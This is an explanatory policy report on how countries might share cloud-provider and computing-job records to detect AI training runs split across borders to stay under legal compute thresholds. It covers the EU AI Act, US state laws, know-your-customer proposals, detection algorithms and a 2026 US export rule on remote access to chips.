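# Sharing information between countries to detect AI training runs split across borders

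## What a split training run is and what each country can see of it

Several recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation, called the legal threshold. Training turns a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, into a working model. A computer feeds the network examples, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. A training run is all the computation that produces a model, wherever it takes place. Lawmakers measure a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

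A training run can be divided between buildings or countries. A split run is one whose parts take place in two or more countries, whatever the developer's reason for dividing it. The authorities in each country may see only a computing job that looks too small to matter. If they exchanged records on cloud customers and computing jobs, they might recognise the pieces as one run. Tax offices, derivatives regulators and financial intelligence units (the national offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions) already exchange comparable records.

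### Two ways to divide a run

As a rule of thumb, training a language model of the usual design takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment, on which it trains. Two of these operations are used to produce an output, and four to calculate how each parameter should change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, also treat computation as typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Because the total is a sum over examples, a developer can split the computation in any way that it can split the data.

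The simplest way to split a training run is by time. A developer trains on the first part of the data in one data centre, saves the state of the model to a file, and continues training from that file in another data centre. The sites never have to run at the same time, and the only data sent between them is that file, once per move. For the largest models, the file is several terabytes. A developer that trains a model on general text in one place and refines its behaviour in another has already split a run this way, perhaps without thinking of it as a split.

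Alternatively, the sites can work in parallel. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes this method, called data parallelism, in which each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data and then synchronises its parameters with the other copies. Traditionally, the copies synchronised so often that they needed very fast links inside one cluster of chips. In low-communication training, distant sites exchange updates rarely, and newer algorithms cut the intensity of synchronisation by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet links can suffice. The copies of INTELLECT-1, a model trained jointly by volunteers on several continents, synchronised once every 38 minutes.

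It is less certain how well split training works for larger models. The intercontinental runs that Kryś and colleagues cite produced models of about 10 billion parameters, which did worse on benchmarks than other models of their size. Large companies, however, can avoid slow links by leasing or laying fibre between their own sites.

Developers have an ordinary reason to split a training run across data centres, which is that few places can supply enough electricity for the largest runs. Those of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, enough for some 80,000 households, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Splitting a run lets several smaller data centres each supply part of the power. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances between them. A split run is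 therefore not evidence of bad intent. Dividing or altering computing jobs to avoid a rule is called compute structuring, by analogy with splitting cash deposits to stay under a bank's reporting limit. From outside, it can look the same as a run split for ordinary reasons.

### An example: one run, three countries

For example, a developer might train a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the run needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, FLOP. The developer hires three compute providers (companies that rent out computing power), one in each of countries A, B and C, and gives each a third of the work. Each country has a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The whole run exceeds the threshold by a fifth, but each provider carries out only 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is all the computation its country's authorities can see.

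One can estimate a training job's compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the job achieves. Nvidia's H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second and achieves about 40 per cent of that in large training runs. At that rate, each provider needs about 11,600 chips for 100 days to supply 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A customer that size is big, but not unusual for a large cloud company.

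The provider knows the first three factors and has to guess the last. If the authorities assumed a range of 30 to 50 per cent for it, they would put each part at 3 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the three parts together at 0.9 to 1.5 × 10^26. Because the threshold lies inside that range, even with complete records from A, B and C the authorities could establish only that a run of about the regulated size had taken place. They would still have to ask the developer whether it exceeded the threshold.

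If A and B exchange records but C does not, their combined total is 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still under the threshold. In this example, no two countries can establish the breach without the third country's records.

A lower reporting floor, the size above which a provider must report a single job or customer, would get more parts of a split run reported. With a floor of 10^25 FLOP, all three providers would have to report, and the developer would need at least twelve equal parts to stay at or below the floor. But each country would still have only a report of one lawful-looking job of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Linking the three reports requires comparable records, a shared customer or owner, or matching times and traffic, which the detection proposals address.

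### Who must report today

The laws now in force or about to take effect mostly put the duty on the developer. The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider (the company that puts it on the market, usually the developer) must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider must also notify the European Commission, and this duty can arise before training ends. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the Act, it applies when providers know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

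Only the Commission enforces these duties. On the developer's side, at least, a run split between, say, France, Spain and Finland therefore involves one authority to notify and no gap between national authorities. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which was based on 2023 technology, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. At 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the example run is twelve times the threshold, and each third is four times the threshold. However, the data centres that carry out the thirds do not have to notify the Commission under this part of the Act.

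American thresholds are ten times higher and derive from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure remained in use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, traces the high computing thresholds in state bills back to the order.

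California's SB 53 was the first of the state frontier AI laws to take effect, on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, whose final version Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California uses the same two thresholds. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois went further than the others by making large developers pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance.

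Federal law could still override these statutes. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funds for states with "onerous" ones, but only Congress can pass a law that overrides them. A draft bill from June 2026 would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, two of its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a national framework (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). As of 17 September, however, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached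 the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One of the eleven would place transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties on developers of advanced AI. If a bill of that type displaced the state laws, the duty would still fall on the developer, but under federal law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for AI systems whose cumulative training computation reaches a threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 FLOP. The company behind the system must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. Here too, the duties fall on that company and not on the data centre it rents.

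### Duties on developers and duties on providers

The legal effect of splitting a run depends heavily on who bears the duty. A developer knows its whole run. If a law binds developers and counts cumulative computation, the developer in the example must add up the parts in A, B and C and meet whatever requirements apply to the total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Splitting a run across borders is therefore not a lawful way to avoid the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, provided the law applies to the developer at all (the RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York). A company with no business in a jurisdiction may fall outside its law, but this is equally true of a company that trains everything in one place.

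A compute provider can see only the part of a training run that it hosts. If countries A, B and C had placed their reporting duty on providers, with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, all three providers could have complied without any authority receiving a report. Few AI safety laws place such a duty on providers. California's SB 1047 would have covered compute providers as well as developers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers. The United States does regulate data centres and their foreign customers through export controls, most recently in November 2026, but for other reasons.

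Requiring developers to declare their training runs would be enough to deal with split runs only if developers always told the truth and regulators always knew who the developers were. Neither can be taken for granted. By exchanging records, countries could check what developers declare and find those who declare nothing.

Suppose the developer of the example run reports a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP to its regulator and leaves out the part in country C. The declaration is consistent with everything A and B can see, and only C's records contradict it. The authorities already have a name to search for, so asking C about that one customer might be enough.

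Officials can check a developer's declaration only if it contains details to check, and the laws require different details. The AI Act requires providers to document the computation and training time behind a model and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Under the New York law, which takes its language from California's, the transparency report covers the developer's contact details, the model's release date, languages, uses and restrictions, and a summary of the risk assessments. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists neither a FLOP total nor training sites among the report's items, so an official who received job records from abroad would have little on file to compare them with.

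A developer that stays silent is harder to find, because nobody has a name to start from. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that SB 53 has no registration requirement that would let California identify the developers it covers, and that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for independent verification. They write about models that companies use only in-house, but their point that "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel" applies more generally. When a model is not on the market, no users, reviewers or rivals draw attention to it, and the computing job may be the only trace of it that anyone other than the developer holds.

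New York does better than California on this point. Large frontier developers must file a statement that gives their names and addresses and, if they are privately held, everyone who owns 5 per cent or more. But a revenue test determines which developers count as large, so a young company with billions from investors and hardly any sales could carry out the example run, count as a frontier developer, and never have to file. If a large developer fails to file, the state office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the attorney general can pursue civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Those sums are small compared with the cost of renting the chips for the example run, which would be around $170 million at two dollars per chip-hour.

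Kryś and colleagues say that low-communication methods make parallel structuring much more feasible, but that they do not know how likely anyone is to attempt it. No case has been publicly confirmed. The state laws impose mild duties, mostly publication and incident reports, so a large company with a reputation to protect has little reason to commit fraud to avoid them. If a law required a licence or forbade runs above a certain size, a developer would have far more to gain from hiding a run as three modest-looking jobs in three countries.

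### What AI authorities already exchange

Government bodies that deal with advanced AI talk to one another. The best-known forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the network's output as joint tests of AI models, including an exercise on agents in July 2025, and a February 2026 statement of common ground on automated evaluations. Bilateral memoranda are similar. The April 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States provides for joint testing, shared research on the capabilities and risks of models, and staff exchanges.

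All of this concerns how models behave once they exist. Neither the network's published work nor the British-American memorandum sets up a channel for sharing records of cloud customers or computing jobs, and it is hard to see what the institutes could share through one. They mostly test models, often under agreements with developers, such as those the American institute has with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A company that hides a run will not volunteer the model for a test. Regulators with legal powers hold somewhat more information, though it also comes from developers. The Commission has its notifications, which are subject to the AI Act's confidentiality provisions, and the New York office may share developers' reports with other government agencies.

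The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, also compared how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. The countries include the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Fourteen had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms, common standards and shared evaluation methods. Seven had them for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Six had them for a group of domestic tasks that includes registering AI assets and auditing activity, which is about the closest the comparison comes to the kind of record a split run would leave.

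All three countries in the example run have to take part. Of the 2,024 possible trios among the 24 countries, only 35, fewer than one in fifty, consist entirely of countries from the seven. This calculation is crude, since large data centres cluster in a few places and developers do not choose countries at random. It also gives too favourable a picture, because the indicator covers warnings and case reports about AI risks in general, so a country can score well without ever having sent another government the record of a computing job.

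## Detecting a split run from cloud providers' records

Compute providers have to collect records of computing jobs before governments can exchange them. The first proposals for such records involved only the US government and mostly dealt with runs at a single provider. Researchers later examined whether the same records could reveal a run divided among several providers.

### From bank customers to cloud customers

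*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes extending a banking requirement to American compute providers, who would establish the identity and ownership of any customer renting more than a set amount of computation. Providers would not need to see customers' code or data, because they bill by the chip-hour and chip-hours can be converted into FLOP. Each provider would track a customer's running total, with warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.

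In the example run, each provider carries out 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40 per cent of the threshold, which is too little to trigger even the first warning. Egan and Heim expected customers to spread purchases among providers and suggested that providers share information to find those who do, though American competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how providers could identify the type of job a customer is running (workload classification) and measure how much computation it uses (compute accounting). Providers already hold most of the data for both, because they need it for billing and maintenance. To limit the intrusion, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would work for a run in one place but would miss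 a split run, because none of the three providers in the example has reason to suspect one.

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a reporting duty for American providers. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have given them 15 days to report any transaction that they knew could result in a foreign customer training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by March 2025. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily tell the department about suspected misuse, according to the Indian news agency IANS in *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Under this bill too, a provider that hosts a third of a run and sees nothing unusual in it would have nothing to report.

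### Five assumptions

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives the most detailed design for recognising a split run. Seferis and Fist argue for the design step by step but did not test it on real cloud data, and they note that public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent the training of the most advanced models. The design depends on five assumptions.

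They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can train such models. That may be true, but a provider could host part of a split run without being able to host all of it. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, only a minority of which contain AI chips. Countries would need records from every provider that could host a sizeable part of a run, and a register of chips could help them find those providers.

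Seferis and Fist also assume that providers can record the main measurements of each job without looking at its contents, and that they can verify who their customers are. Large cloud companies already do something close to both. The fourth assumption is that providers report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body. Detecting a run split across countries A, B and C depends on this reporting. Seferis and Fist consider it technically easy and expect the difficulty to be political, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate.

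Finally, Seferis and Fist assume that no developer would accept a training run longer than about 18 months. A large run typically takes about 100 days. They count it as a success if the risk of detection forces an evader to spread a run over three years or more, because the model will be out of date by the time it is finished.

### Sorting single jobs

Seferis and Fist's first algorithm sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". The provider first asks the customer what the job is for, and classifies it as training if the customer says it is. Otherwise the provider compares three measurements with fixed limits: the total computation, the computation per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training. If it reaches one or two, it is potentially training, and if it reaches none, it is non-training.

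For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP on total computation. They would set the limit on computation per second low enough that training a frontier model under it would take at least three or four years. They give no figure for this limit, but 10^26 FLOP over three years is about 10^18 FLOP per second, which about 2,600 H100 chips can supply at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The limit on link speed would match the best connections between AI chips.

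Each third of the example run uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP at a rate of 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Training one model on 11,600 chips also requires very fast links between them, so the algorithm would class each third as training whatever the customer declared. Seferis and Fist also say that a customer can disguise a job only by adding activity to it, not by removing the computation that training needs.

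Some experimental evidence suggests that providers could tell training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran about 1,400 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and had a program sort them using only routine readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The program was right 98.2 per cent of the time and mistook 3.06 per cent of the non-training jobs for training. But they ran the jobs themselves, on at most eight chips at a time, so the results may not carry over to a cluster of thousands.

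All of these methods rely on providers reporting honestly. Some large developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the companies that do, and Heim and colleagues warn that this gives both sides an incentive to report falsely. An electricity meter would be harder to influence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which power readings were used to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A meter can show that a site is training a model, but not whether a site abroad is training the same one.

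### Adding jobs together

The second algorithm looks for runs made up of several jobs. It starts from one customer and lists all of that customer's jobs, including those booked for the future. Within every possible time window, it picks out the jobs that could be training. (The printed version selects only those classed as "potentially training". This must be a slip, since it would leave out the jobs classed as "training" outright.)

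The algorithm then adds up the computation of consecutive jobs. It marks the customer for inspection if the sum reaches the legal threshold, or if the sum divided by the total time reaches the limit on computation per second. The test doesn't use data traffic, which makes sense because a developer that moves a run from one site to the next sends only one file per move.

A large company may run many unrelated jobs at the same time, so the algorithm adds parallel jobs together only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. It then applies the same two tests to the total. A final step covers runs that are split both into successive jobs and into parallel ones.

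Suppose the developer of the example run signs all three contracts in its own name, and A, B and C pool their records. If the parts ran one after another, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the algorithm marks the developer for inspection. The result is the same if the parts ran in parallel and the sites exchanged enough data.

Without country C's records, the total stays below the threshold. But each third of the run exceeds the limit on computation per second more than fourfold, so country A could mark the developer for inspection without any foreign records. At that rate, the developer would reach 10^26 FLOP in 250 days. A cannot tell from its own records whether the developer reached that total by continuing the run elsewhere. It would have to ask the developer, and it would need B's and C's records to check the answer.

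### What A, B and C would have to send

To apply both algorithms across borders, each country would need to send roughly the following for every large job.

| Record | Country A's entry for the example run | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's legal name, address and registration or tax number | The developer's details | Linking jobs of the same customer |
| People who own or control the customer | Names, dates of birth, nationalities | Linking customers with different names |
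| Source of payment, and internet addresses used to manage the account | A bank account and an office network | Checking the link |
| Type and number of chips, start and end dates | 11,600 H100s for 100 days | Calculating the computation and putting jobs in order |
| Estimated computation and the efficiency assumed | 4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed | Adding jobs up |
| Speed of the links between servers | Fast enough for large-scale training | Classifying the job |
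| Amount, time and destination of data leaving the site | Transfers to the sites in B and C | Linking parallel jobs |
| Customer's declared purpose and the provider's classification | Training | Deciding which jobs to add |

The rule the United States proposed in 2024 would have collected much of this information. It listed the customer, the ultimate beneficial owner, the means of payment, the IP addresses, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the chip model. It did not list the number of chips, which another country would need to recalculate the estimate of operations, or the data traffic between sites, which the algorithm needs for parallel jobs. It also exempted American customers with only American owners, so if country A were the United States and the developer were such a customer, A would have no record to send.

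Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing data on chips and hours, but could fake much of the information about who they are. When countries combine their records, the chip and hour figures would therefore be more reliable than the customer names used to match them.

Because the second algorithm includes booked jobs, it could in principle detect a split run before it starts, but only if countries send records when a customer places an order. If countries exchange records once a year, a 100-day run might finish before the next exchange.

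### How low the reporting floor has to be

Countries can only exchange records they collect. If they required reports only above the legal threshold, none of the three providers in the example would file one. Seferis and Fist therefore suggest a reporting floor of 10^24 for single jobs. The developer would then have to split the run into at least 120 equal parts to keep each part at or below the floor.

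Heim and colleagues are less concerned that developers will evade the threshold by splitting runs. They argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to stay under a threshold set slightly above current models. This holds for a run ten times the threshold, but the example run exceeds the threshold by only a fifth, so two providers would be enough.

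Dean Ball objects to thresholds of this kind altogether. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written for his newsletter Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024, he argued that a threshold for customer checks gives anyone who wants to avoid them "precise instructions for how to do so". They would divide the run into pieces that stay below the threshold at each facility, and he thought three or four pieces might be enough. He did not know whether a developer could split a run between data centres of different companies, or between different types of chip, and he was not very worried that the leading American companies would try.

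Pooled records answer part of this objection. Ball had in mind a rule applied to each facility separately, whereas a pooled system adds the pieces up. A reporting floor is also published, so a developer could try to stay below that instead. But if it divided the example run into 120 consecutive jobs of 10^24 FLOP each, it would have to complete each job in about four and a half days to finish within 18 months. That would take some 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than twice the limit. A floor should therefore cover computation per second as well as total computation, so that providers also report short, intense jobs. Many small sites working in parallel would stay below both limits, so the objection still applies to them if developers can divide training that finely.

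### The cost of false alarms

Seferis and Fist prefer too many inspections to too few. They reason that only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, so unnecessary inspections would not be too burdensome. But their limits would cover many more companies, because a job of 10^24 FLOP takes about 290 H100s for 100 days, which costs around $1.4 million at two dollars per chip-hour.

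Classification errors would cause some of the false alarms. If providers in the three countries ran 1,000 large jobs a year that were not training, a classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's error rate would mistake about 31 of them for training. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of a provider reporting a customer to a regulator.

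Actual training jobs are likely to be a bigger problem. A company that trains ten separate models one after another, each with 10^25 FLOP, reaches the threshold in the second algorithm without having trained any regulated model. The same can happen with a single model, because developers run experiments before the final run. Egan and Heim note that total use can be two to four times the computation used in the final run. A developer whose final run takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP may have used between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10^26 altogether. As calculated above, the limit on computation per second would flag every customer that trains on more than about 2,600 H100s, even for a day.

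A false alarm handled within one country may only require the customer to answer a few questions and provide some documents. If the records are sent abroad, a foreign government also learns how much computing power a law-abiding company has rented, for how long and from whom, which the company's competitors would like to know. Countries could limit these disclosures by collecting records above a low threshold but sending abroad only those that their own regulator could not clear up with the customer. They would then miss cases in which the customer gave a convincing but false explanation.

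### One developer, three companies

So far the developer has used its own name in every country. The second algorithm starts from a customer's identity and looks only at that customer's jobs. If a separate company signs the contract in each country, the algorithm runs three times, finds 4 × 10^25 FLOP each time, and never adds the three together. These companies could be ordinary subsidiaries rather than fronts, since large firms routinely set one up in each country where they do business.

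Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could protect privacy by reporting customer identifiers instead of legal names. But if each provider assigns its own identifiers, the records of A, B and C will not match even when the customer is the same company. Financial intelligence units already match records without disclosing names, but doing so requires a shared method.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers instead report a foreign customer to the customer's home government, to avoid privacy disputes between allies. This would also help detect some split runs. If the developer is based in A and rents under its own name, A would receive the reports from B and C and, with its own, have all three. But if the developer rents through a local subsidiary in each country, each report would stay in that country.

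The obvious remedy is to link companies through their owners. The proposed American rule defined a beneficial owner as a person who has substantial control of the customer or holds at least 25 per cent of it. Egan and Heim expect this information to be easy to obtain because companies already give it to their banks. But they also expect some developers to hide behind shell companies, a problem tax authorities have long struggled with.

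If ownership records fail, investigators could stop looking for a single customer behind the jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that one actor may be coordinating jobs from different cloud customers. This is prudent, but it makes adding up job sizes nearly useless. A list of 1,000 reported jobs contains about 166 million possible groups of three, and any three jobs the size of those in the example would together exceed the threshold. Only other evidence, such as payments, timing or data traffic, could show which jobs belong together.

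### Sites that rarely communicate

For parallel jobs, the most direct evidence is the data that the sites send each other. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of the example model's parameters is 2 terabytes. If the three sites synchronised every 38 minutes, as INTELLECT-1's did, each would send about 3,800 copies in 100 days, or 7,600 terabytes. That averages 7 gigabits per second, which a provider that meters its customers' traffic should be able to see.

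Whether the algorithm would react depends on its limit for data exchange. Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of the model by the expected number of updates during training, then reduce the product by a "few orders of magnitude" for safety. If the example run took a million updates, the product would be 2 million terabytes. The sites would exceed the limit if it were set at a thousandth of that (2,000 terabytes), but not if it were set at a hundredth (20,000 terabytes).

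Seferis and Fist argue that low-communication training should not defeat their method. Even if sites exchanged 1,000 times less data than usual, they say, the amount for a frontier model would still be large and would move at regular intervals. They add that a training job normally exchanges no data with the outside world, so any such traffic is suspicious, and that the low-communication experiments they knew of involved models of at most 1 billion parameters.

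These reasons have become weaker. Later intercontinental runs produced models ten times as large, although still only a hundredth of the size of the example model. Kryś and colleagues doubt that regular intervals would remain recognisable if a developer tried to avoid them. Large companies also now split runs for ordinary reasons, so outside traffic is a weaker sign of evasion than it was. Low-communication training therefore makes pooled records less conclusive, but it also makes them more necessary. Kryś and colleagues think that providers might detect parallel structuring by monitoring how much data a site exchanges and with which internet addresses, but that this will be difficult unless providers share information.

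Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if sites can train with almost no exchange of data. They note that some models consist of many specialised parts, called experts, which developers might train separately and combine at the end. Researchers have reported success with this on a small scale, but Seferis and Fist do not consider the results comparable to frontier training. Kryś and colleagues add that post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's abilities, is particularly well suited to sites with slow connections.

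The sites might also be too small to require reporting. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether developers could escape registration rules based on cluster size by training on small, dispersed hardware. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make tracking computing power harder and more intrusive. It also suggests that internet service providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or that intelligence agencies could search for such runs directly. In either case, the evidence would no longer come from compute providers, and countries would need a different agreement to share it.

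## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to data centres

One government may be able to collect records from many countries without those countries sharing information with each other. The United States has some power to do this because its export law covers most advanced AI chips wherever they are. The US remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), has applied since 19 November 2026. It requires a supplier to get a US licence before selling such chips to a foreign data centre that the supplier knows will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies whether or not the government of the data centre's country agrees.

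The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) The rule is meant to stop companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy, not to find large training runs. But to enforce it, the bureau has to know who rents computing power on a large scale, and where.

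### From chips to customers

Cloud services used to be largely outside US export controls. The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the controls. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

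The new rule regulates such rentals by controlling the chips. A company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that gives a covered customer significant computing power, directly or indirectly. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking where the chips will go. A covered customer is a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

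The duty still applies after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for other purposes and later starts renting them to a Chinese company on a large scale, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must obtain a licence. This holds even for a company that had no part in the original export, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also continues to cover a US-origin chip after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server.

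Data centres that provided such services before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The department issued the rule without consulting the public, but is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing speed. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 H100s, or fewer of a faster chip.

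This is a low threshold for detecting large runs. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Seferis and Fist's limit on computation per second equals about 2,600 H100s, more than three times as many. In the example run, each of the three providers supplies 11,600 H100s, or about 184 million TPP, fifteen times the US threshold. If the developer were Chinese, each provider would need a licence for its own part, however the developer divided the run.

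### Linked data centres

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers" combined. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network lets them operate as a single unit, pooling resources, sharing work and copying data to each other. The connection can be digital. Sites in countries A, B and C that a cloud company runs as one system would fit this description. If each site gave a Chinese customer 500 H100s, none would reach the threshold alone, but the combined 1,500 would be almost twice the threshold.

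Three unrelated providers that share a customer probably do not count as linked, because the description concerns how the facilities work together, not who rents them. If the developer trains at one site after another and moves a file between them, the sites do not share resources or balance workloads.

Parallel training is a harder case because the developer's servers at the three sites regularly exchange updates, so they arguably operate as a single unit. But the developer's software, rather than the providers' networks, connects them, and each provider may be unaware of the other two. Even if the sites counted as linked, a supplier would need a licence only if it knew about the connection.

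The answer matters most for runs divided into many small parts. To complete the example run in 100 days without exceeding the threshold at any site, a Chinese developer would need 46 sites with about 760 H100s each. If the run lasted 18 months, the longest that Seferis and Fist consider plausible, nine sites of that size would be enough. The developer could find nine sites much more easily than 46, but it would still have to train across all of them at once, using low-communication methods that nobody has publicly shown to work for a model of this size.

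The developer might also split the rental within one data centre among several subsidiaries. The rule's background section refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which could mean that the data centre should count each subsidiary's share separately. Morrison Foerster writes of access for "companies", which suggests that the data centre should add the shares together.

Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects for comments. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. An operator could go further and disconnect its small sites from each other so that they no longer count as linked, but a customer could still connect them over the internet.

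The bureau could prevent this by adding up everything that one corporate group rents, regardless of how the sites are connected. But each provider knows only what it rents out itself, so the bureau would have to calculate the total and would need reports on rentals below 12,000,000 TPP, which do not require a licence.

### Who the customer is and what it computes

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including whether persons in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control them. This goes further than the definition of a beneficial owner in the US proposal of January 2024. It would help identify a developer that rents through a different subsidiary in each country, because the subsidiaries share an ultimate parent.

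The licence requirement, however, depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A start-up with Chinese founders, a head office in Singapore and no parent company might therefore not need a licence, although the ownership check would reveal its founders. The checks may also conflict with the law in some countries. The law firm Parker Poe (2026), writing about a separate US ownership rule, warned that European data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that the bureau demands.

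The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But a customer can train a language model on the same chips, so a provider that relies on the exemption needs a way to tell the two apart. This is harder than the workload classification that Heim and colleagues described, because developers also train recommender systems. The provider therefore has to find out what kind of model the customer is training, and measurements of power and memory may not reveal that.

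### Earlier American attempts

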